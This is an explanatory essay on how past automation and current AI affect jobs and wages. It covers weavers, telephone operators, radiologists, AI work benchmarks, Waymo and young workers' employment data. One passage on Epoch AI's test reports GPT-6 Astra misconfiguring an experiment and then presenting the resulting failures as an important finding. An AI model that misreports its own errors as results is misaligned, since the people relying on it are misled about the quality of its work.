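Two waves of automation in quick succession had opposite results for cotton workers in Britain. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how machines transformed spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours by 1780, and 300 by about 1795.

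Some hand spinners lost their work, but people still had to weave the cheap machine-spun yarn, which they did on handlooms at home. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. The last two decades of the eighteenth century became known as the golden age of weaving. In terms of the models discussed earlier, spinning and weaving were complements, so automating one made the other more valuable.

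Then the power loom automated weaving. Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Over a few decades, several hundred thousand weavers lost their livelihoods to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less than the weavers once had and worked in dangerous factories. The power loom was probably not the only cause of the early fall in wages, because factories adopted it in large numbers only during the 1810s. The Napoleonic Wars also made food expensive, and weaving was prone to overcrowding because anyone could learn it.

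Weavers had few other jobs to move to. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new kinds of labour-intensive work became widespread only after about 1850, too late for most weavers. They also blame politics. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law barred workers from bargaining collectively, so employers could keep most of the gains.

The two waves also misled economists at the time. The historians John and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that many economists had seen weaving absorb the displaced spinners and concluded that machinery would be equally painless everywhere. In 1819, when weavers' pay had been falling for years, Ricardo still told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He later changed his mind, and the weavers' protests may have helped to persuade him.

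### Engels' pause

Whether workers in general suffered as the weavers did is more controversial. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen's figures fall into two phases:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

In the first phase, labour's share of income fell from about 60% towards 50%, while the return on capital rose from around 10% a year to over 20%. Labour's share had returned to its old level by about 1900. Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce and so earned high profits. Capitalists saved and invested much of those profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to keep up with output.

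This resembles Korinek and Suh's bout-of-automation scenario. Each new mill made labour scarcer because someone had to run it, but capital that could run itself would not have that effect.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that labour's share of income fell. Using newer estimates of national output, he finds that labour received 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, at the expense of landowners' rents.

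Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of adjusting wages for prices. Workers' living standards depended on the price of what they bought, such as bread, while their share of national income depended on the price of what the country produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Wages could therefore keep pace with the value of output per worker while buying only a little more food. Allen had to use consumer prices for both purposes because better figures for the price of national output did not yet exist.

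The two are closer on living standards. Crafts agrees that real earnings grew more slowly than output, but finds a much smaller gap, with output per worker rising by 16% and real earnings by 12% between 1770 and 1820. He thinks even that was a good result, because such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Other historians estimate even larger wage gains, although Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their figures.

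If Crafts is right, workers gained little in these decades mainly because output per worker grew slowly, by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. The period would then be a poor precedent for AGI, which would be expected to raise output very quickly. The collapse in weavers' pay, however, is not in dispute.

### Telephone operators

The best evidence on individual workers comes from the American telephone system. Until the late 1910s, operators connected nearly every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, and the job was one of the most common for those under 20. Then AT&T, which ran most of the network, began to install dial telephones and mechanical switches that let callers connect their own calls.

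In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) use the city-by-city switch to dial telephones to measure its effect on operators' jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while the similar town of Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The switch took only a few minutes. In a sample of 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which switched by 1940, they find that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately after a switch.

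Women already working as operators were hard to trace because they often changed their names when they married. The researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to link about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, then compared them with operators in cities without dial service and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, women over 25 whose exchange had switched to dial were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among women of any age who were still working, those from dial cities were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid kind of work.

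These averages include many women who would have left the job anyway, since as many as 40% of operators quit each year. A US government survey covered 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, such as shop assistant, clerk or waitress. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, and the limited wage data for the period show no sign that their pay fell. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become easy to hire, which is the reinstatement effect.

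The loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth of other jobs in manufacturing towns, which had less office work, and in places that the Depression hit hard. The episode was also small, removing nearly 2% of young women's jobs in a city, and it came at a time when employers wanted more and more clerical staff.

AT&T took decades to replace telephone operators with mechanical switching. Inventors had developed the technology in the 1880s, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). AT&T experimented with it in 1902 but found that it compared poorly with operators on cost and performance. The share of the company's telephones with dials reached only 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchanges closed in 1978.

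### Bank tellers

In a happier example, described by the economist James Bessen, cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s and took over tellers' most common task. Each branch then needed about a third fewer tellers. But branches also became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers held up for decades. Tellers spent more of their time selling services and sorting out customers' problems.

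In the working-paper version of their study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) contrast bank tellers with telephone operators, whose experience shows that automation can harm the people already doing the job. The difference is that a cash machine did only part of a teller's work, whereas a mechanical switch did nearly everything a local operator did.

Since about 2010, however, the number of tellers has fallen a long way, as customers have increasingly banked by phone and computer and banks have closed branches. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but mobile banking made branches unnecessary for most purposes. An economist studying tellers in 2005 would have concluded that automation preserved their jobs, much as one studying weavers in 1795 would have concluded that machines made them prosperous.

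### The cases compared

| Case | Work affected | Speed | Other work open to those displaced | Who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses, US | Nearly all the work horses did | About 90% fewer in the 42 years after 1918 | None, apart from recreation | Neither the working horses nor their successors |
| Farm workers, US | An industry with about 13 million workers in 1910 | Roughly halved in 50 years | Factory, shop and office jobs | The workforce as a whole, often through the next generation |
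| Handloom weavers, Britain | One large trade | Real pay more than halved in 14 years | Very little until about 1850 | Later generations; few of the weavers |
| Telephone operators, US | About 2% of women's jobs | Overnight in each city, about 60 years nationally | Office and restaurant work | Later entrants fully; older operators only partly |
| Bank tellers, US | The commonest task in one job | Gradual from the 1970s | Other tasks in the branch | Tellers as a group, until customers stopped needing branches |

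The human cases differ in who recovered, but in each the machine took over a small part of what people could do. People who found new jobs within a few years, such as the young women, did so when other employers were already expanding. For others, such as the weavers, decades passed before enough new work appeared.

None of these past transitions affected a large share of jobs quickly, as AI might. Farming lost millions of workers, but over half a century. Dial telephones replaced a city's operators overnight, but the operators were a small part of its workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AI could reach a much larger share of employment, though they expect most jobs at risk today to disappear less abruptly than the operators' did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that generative AI has spread faster than any earlier technology with comparable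 data, including the personal computer and the internet. But a technology can spread long before it replaces anyone, as cash machines did.

### What a record of recoveries can show

Workers' recovery from past automation is consistent with two theories. One is that workers always recover, because an economy always finds a use for people. The other is that they recover only as long as there is enough work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Both predict that people would eventually find work after the power loom, the tractor and the dial telephone, because none of those machines could type a letter or nurse a patient. These cases therefore give no reason to favour one theory over the other, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't either.

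The theories disagree only about machines that can also do every other job the displaced workers could move to. Human workers have never faced such machines. The nearest precedent is the horse, which fits the second theory, but it is a single case and horses differ from people in many other ways. The past therefore provides very little evidence that wages would survive AGI, and little direct evidence that they would collapse. That question has to be settled by arguments like those of Korinek, Restrepo and Smith.

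History is much more informative about AI that takes over some tasks and leaves many others to people than about AI that can do nearly all of them. In the first case, it gives good reason to expect that the number of jobs would eventually recover, but also reason to expect that many of the people who lost their jobs would never make up the loss. Some past recoveries came too late for the workers whom machines had displaced. A weaver aged 45 in 1815, for example, would have been at least 80 when the jobs of the 1850s appeared.

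The precedents also suggest that employers may not replace workers as soon as AI can do their jobs. AT&T took nearly a century to adopt a machine that did a single, well-defined task, and farmers kept horses for decades after buying tractors. Both waited until the machine was good and cheap enough for their circumstances. This evidence is not very strong, because software needs no copper wiring and a firm can install it everywhere at once.

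### What a claim that this time is different must establish

Many past warnings about machines were wrong because people considered only the jobs the machines were about to destroy. In 1589, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars, according to Chicago Booth Review. Someone who correctly counted every switchboard job lost in the 1920s could still have been wrong about young women's prospects, because they would move into secretarial jobs in offices that did not yet employ any secretaries.

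Someone who predicts that AI will make labour unimportant has to show that machines will be able to do the jobs displaced workers could move into, as well as the jobs they have now. If AI can write code and answer customers' calls, it would also have to do most of the work that programmers and call-centre staff could retrain for, including physical work and jobs that do not exist yet. Korinek builds this into his definition of transformative AI, which covers new cognitive tasks as well as existing ones. The definition makes the argument consistent, but we can't tell from economic history whether anyone will build such a system. Predictions that machines would soon do all human work have failed before because nobody had built machines that could do it.

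The machines would also have to be cheap and plentiful enough to do those jobs. Mechanical switches could connect telephone calls decades before they could do so more cheaply than operators.

The timing would also have to differ from that of earlier transitions. The argument for a lasting collapse is stronger if machines improve at most kinds of work at the same time, so that the jobs people would move into disappear along with the ones they leave. If AI instead took over office work in the 2020s and robots took over physical work in the 2060s, displaced office workers would have forty years to do other work, and the result might look like the move out of farming.

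It takes much less evidence to show that AI could cut the pay of a large occupation for a generation than to show that it could make human labour economically marginal. The power loom could only weave, yet it cut handloom weavers' pay for a generation, so AI does not have to do every kind of work to have a similar effect.

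## Whether AI can do whole jobs or only parts of them

The best AI models now match or beat professionals at many individual office tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he points out that this standard leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. AI would have to do those jobs before it could make human labour economically marginal, and doing most of the tasks in a job is often not enough to do the whole job.

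### Why jobs are hard to split

Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing a program and four hours debugging it. If AI writes the code instantly, the work takes half as long only if debugging still takes four hours. It could take longer, because people find errors faster in code they wrote themselves. If debugging the AI's code takes six hours, the programmer saves a quarter of the original time, and if it takes eight, the programmer saves none. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) uses coding and debugging to suggest why AI can automate so many small tasks without a large effect on productivity. The advantage of debugging one's own code would also explain why "coder" and "debugger" are not separate jobs.

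*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI learns to do. The worker can keep doing the whole job with AI as an aid, or AI can do that task alone while the worker does the other. Which happens depends on the cost of separating the tasks. If the cost is low, the job is a "weak bundle". AI takes over one task, and employers need fewer people unless customers buy a lot more as the price falls. If the cost is high, the job is a "strong bundle", so the worker does the whole job better with AI's help and keeps a larger share of what customers pay.

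The three economists extend the argument in a 2026 book, *Messy Jobs*. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay by Garicano, gives three reasons why a job might be costly to split:

- **Nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up.** A routine call to customer service can turn into a delicate dispute. Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. It still needed human agents to notice what customers were not saying outright, and a senior manager said that switching constantly between AI and people would cost too much.
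- **Doing one task makes people better at another.** A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.
- **It can be hard to tell who caused a mistake.** If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks, regulators and clients still want someone to hold responsible.

Accountants are Garicano's example of a strong bundle. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers would automate accounting and auditing at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls 6%. Clerks record transactions, which software can do separately. Accountants also apply tax law to a particular client's affairs and sign audits that lenders rely on. The 2034 figures are projections, so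 they can't show that accountants will keep their jobs despite AI.

Travel agents' tasks were less tightly bundled, because customers could book a flight online without needing anything else from an agent. Employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents plan expensive trips for a fee, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Part of that rise may have come from the lowest-paid booking staff losing their jobs, which would lift the average even if nobody got a raise.

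Garicano also argues that organisations need people with the authority to settle conflicts. An electrician and a plumber may need the same wall on the same day, and no contract specifies who goes first. People accept a manager's decision partly because the firm can fire a manager who decides badly. AI has no comparable standing, although Garicano accepts that new laws and institutions could in principle change that. This is a good reason to expect firms to keep some managers, but not a basis for estimating how many they will need.

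Bundling also protects workers only while AI is bad at some part of the job. If AI could both code and debug well, the programmer's problem would disappear, and AI would gain the same advantage from doing both tasks that people have now. A strong bundle could therefore protect people's jobs for years and then stop quite suddenly.

### How many people the remaining work needs

Even if every job keeps some human tasks, there may be fewer jobs. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Each worker could then serve ten times as many customers, so everyone would stay employed only if demand grew tenfold. The table shows how many workers would be needed for every 100 employed before automation, assuming the human tasks take as long as they did.

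| Share of the work that AI takes over | Demand unchanged | Demand doubles | Demand grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The workers who lose out may also be different from those who keep the human tasks. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that bundling can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior job whose task was automated. A law firm might still need a partner to advise clients but no longer need the trainee who reviewed documents.

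### Radiology since 2016

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years are now up. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, according to Chicago Booth Review. These products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen blurry images and help to draft reports. Yet radiologists are in greater demand than before. The college calls the shortage a "crisis", and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Notes on a talk by Garicano at Princeton's Bendheim Center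 for Finance describe radiology as one of the highest-paid medical specialties and report record hiring.

This fits Jones's explanation that reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also check what they find against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, talk to patients and surgeons, and sign the report.

Radiology is weaker evidence about more capable AI, because the past decade shows only what happens when AI does parts of the work. A product that measures organs cannot take over a radiologist's reading of scans, let alone the rest of the job. The shortage also does not prove that AI created demand for radiologists. An ageing population needs more scans, and waiting times might have been longer without the new tools.

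Following Hinton's advice would have done harm even if his forecast had been only a few years early. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so if hospitals had stopped training new ones in 2016, they would have fewer radiologists now, during a shortage.

### Tests that come closest to paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including architecture, product design, animation, data analysis and web applications. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, and together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, one of the test's two developers, reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

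When the test came out in late 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety, the test's other developer, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the top score as 16.1%. Each model had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts.

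Some of the failures would be easy to miss. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. Catching such faults requires opening the files and operating the software, which current AI still does poorly but is getting better at. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

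OpenAI's test of paid work, GDPval, gives much higher scores. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

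GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap with GDPval is partly due to the kind of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound. A low freelance score may therefore understate how much of an ordinary office job AI can do. But in both tests, someone has already decided what needs doing and written it down. Brand and Burnham (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026) expect AI with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

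METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and by early 2026 its estimates for the best models had passed ten hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can usually check the answers. A ten-hour result does not mean that AI can replace someone for a day, because an employer would not accept failure on half of all assignments.

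The measure also seems to work badly outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Even in software, very long projects remain difficult. MirrorCode, a test Epoch AI developed with METR, gives AI weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best score as of July 2026 was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

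### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work comes closer to testing a whole job. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help. The researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of their staff.

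In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Someone would have to check the experiment to catch the error, though a human researcher might find it quickly.

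The November results were better but led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

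No model passed any task, but this result is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If they remove each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always look hard. The sample is small and comes from a single research organisation. The models also got no comments on a first draft, which a human recruit normally would.

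Feedback helps only if a worker learns from it, which matters more in a job than in any single task. An employer would struggle to justify keeping someone who made the same mistakes in the sixth month as in the first. Epoch AI has tested this kind of learning separately by having models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. By July 2026 it had seen little evidence that they learned from experience.

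### What organisations report from the inside

Anthropic has handed over more of its own work to AI than these tests might suggest. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

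Writing code used to take up much of a software engineer's day, so this is a large change, but the figures are weak evidence about whether AI could do the whole job. The 45-fold increase in code may overstate the increase in useful software. The estimate for research relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI research. The two findings could both be right, because leading a piece of work under supervision is much easier than running a research programme unsupervised.

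*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) considers a whole office instead of a single job. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, when it had a staff of about 35. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what that staff did, with AI doing most of the analysis and drafting. People would still go to meetings, brief the president, testify to Congress and try out ideas on other economists.

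Furman had also worked there as a junior economist in the 1990s, tracking data, writing short memos and helping with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job under the direction of senior staff. The other 5% was accompanying the council's chair, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips, where Furman once had to find him a new tie after he spilled something on his.

Seniority alone does not explain the difference. Furman expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, to be safer than some senior economists at his old office. The junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building support for policies, whereas many senior economists mainly write analyses and email them to colleagues. Exposure measures, which count how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, would probably miss this because both offices hire similar people.

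Furman knows the work well, but his figure is a personal judgement, and no administration has tried running the council this way. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do next. If he is right, the council could cut about 25 of its 35 jobs without AI fully automating its work. Junior staff would lose the most, as in Gans's model, and the council would lose the junior work through which people like Furman learned to do the senior jobs. Finding out whether employers are already hiring fewer beginners requires employment data.

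### Driverless cars and robots

None of these tests covers physical work, where the most advanced example is the driverless taxi. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo provides a paid service without a driver, so it comes closer to automating a whole job than any of the office examples.

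But it has not automated all of the driver's job, even on the road. On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops. Ordinary driving makes up nearly all of a taxi driver's work, but the job also includes rare situations such as closed roads, which human drivers handle routinely.

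Waymo also employs people to look after the cars and to advise them remotely when they get stuck. Some of a taxi driver's work, such as cleaning the car, has therefore moved to other workers. This can still save a lot of labour if one person looks after many cars.

General-purpose robots have no comparable record of unsupervised work among the public. A driverless taxi does one task in many places, but a robot that replaced a hotel cleaner would have to make beds, scrub showers, carry linen and notice when a guest had left a passport behind. Epoch AI's February 2026 report, *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots on specific industrial, household and navigation tasks. Such tests help track progress, but they have the same limitation as the office tests, because a robot that can fold a towel may not be able to work a full shift. The need to be physically present partly protects the jobs of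 Furman's ten remaining economists, and for now it does the same for most cleaners, electricians and nurses.

### What would show that AI had automated a whole job

Evidence that AI can do a whole job would have to come from an employer that had removed everyone from a role and kept up the same service long enough for unusual cases to arise, perhaps a year. A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would show only that AI could complete well-specified projects. Layoffs would not be sufficient evidence either, because a firm may cut staff when AI makes the remaining workers faster or when sales are poor.

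It would also have to include the human work that had moved to other people. Suppose an insurer replaces ten claims handlers, who together worked 400 hours a week. If its supervisors, lawyers and engineers now spend 150 hours a week correcting and approving the AI's decisions, the insurer has saved 250 hours a week, but people are still doing more than a third of the work. If customers have to spend longer on each claim, some of the work has passed to them.

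To do the whole job of a claims handler, an AI would have to deal with fraudulent claims, bereaved customers and changes in the law without a person stepping in, and the insurer would have to accept legal responsibility for the AI's decisions without asking an employee to sign them. If several insurers managed this, and the total human time spent on each claim fell almost to zero with no more errors or complaints than before, AI would have automated the job.

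## Whether displacement shows in employment data

If AI can do most of a beginner's work, as Furman believes it can in his old office, we would expect employers to hire fewer beginners. American payroll records show a growing shortfall of workers in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI. National unemployment has not risen alongside this shortfall, and economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

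### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of how susceptible each task is to language models. They then compare workers in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

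Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. This 19% is the study's headline figure, but about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

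Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment across all ages at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%, so the study finds no sign of widespread job losses.

The first version appeared in August 2025. Measured the same way, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in eleven months. (The first version reported 13%, but that figure came from a different calculation, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms.)

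The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often Claude users hand a task over to the model and how often they work on it together. In occupations where the share of handed-over work is one standard deviation higher, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds is about 10 percentage points lower. The link weakens with age. Collaborative use is not linked to lower employment growth among young workers, and it is linked to slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Employment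 of the most exposed young workers has also fallen most steeply in the states that use Claude most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from practice. But they call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

### Other explanations for the gap

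The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic slowed their hiring. Neither seems to explain the gap. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes it, and neither does allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

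The pandemic distorted the figures because exposed occupations did unusually well at first. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier gain and had occurred by November 2022, but that reversal doesn't explain the remaining fall of about 17 points.

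Education might explain some of the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 points, and adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates reduces it to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But AI may be best at what people learn at university. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the unadjusted figures are closer to the truth.

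Remote work is another possible cause of weak junior hiring, since beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which uses online profiles and job advertisements, finds that remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement is probably due to the different data.

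The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points at ADP's clients but 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than the rest. Changes in how the Bureau weights its survey explain part of the discrepancy. ADP's clients also tend to be large, so some young people may have gone to smaller employers.

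The payroll study is therefore strong evidence that hiring has changed in office-based industries, but weak evidence of how much it has changed nationwide. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, warns against treating any single study as definitive.

### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share in occupations exposed to it should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*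 (2026).

Such a broad measure could easily miss the fall in employment that the payroll study found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to Danish government records of pay and hours. The study, quoted on Noahpinion, compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who had not and ruled out effects of more than 2% on average earnings or hours.

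The Danish records are more complete than ADP's, and the study has data on who uses AI. But it covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could not work unsupervised for hours. Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect common to both. For example, if all the firms in an industry hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to improve, firms with and without chatbots would look the same.

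Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, although Anthropic's chief executive has forecast heavy losses of entry-level office jobs.

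The official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so its unemployment figures for programmers or analysts leave out graduates who want such work but have never had a job. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by covering all recent graduates, whatever work they want. Recent graduates' unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high for the summer, and it had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

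Unlike McCrory, Kaymak finds in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They are not losing their jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it measures | Whom it compares | Result |
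|---|---|---|---|
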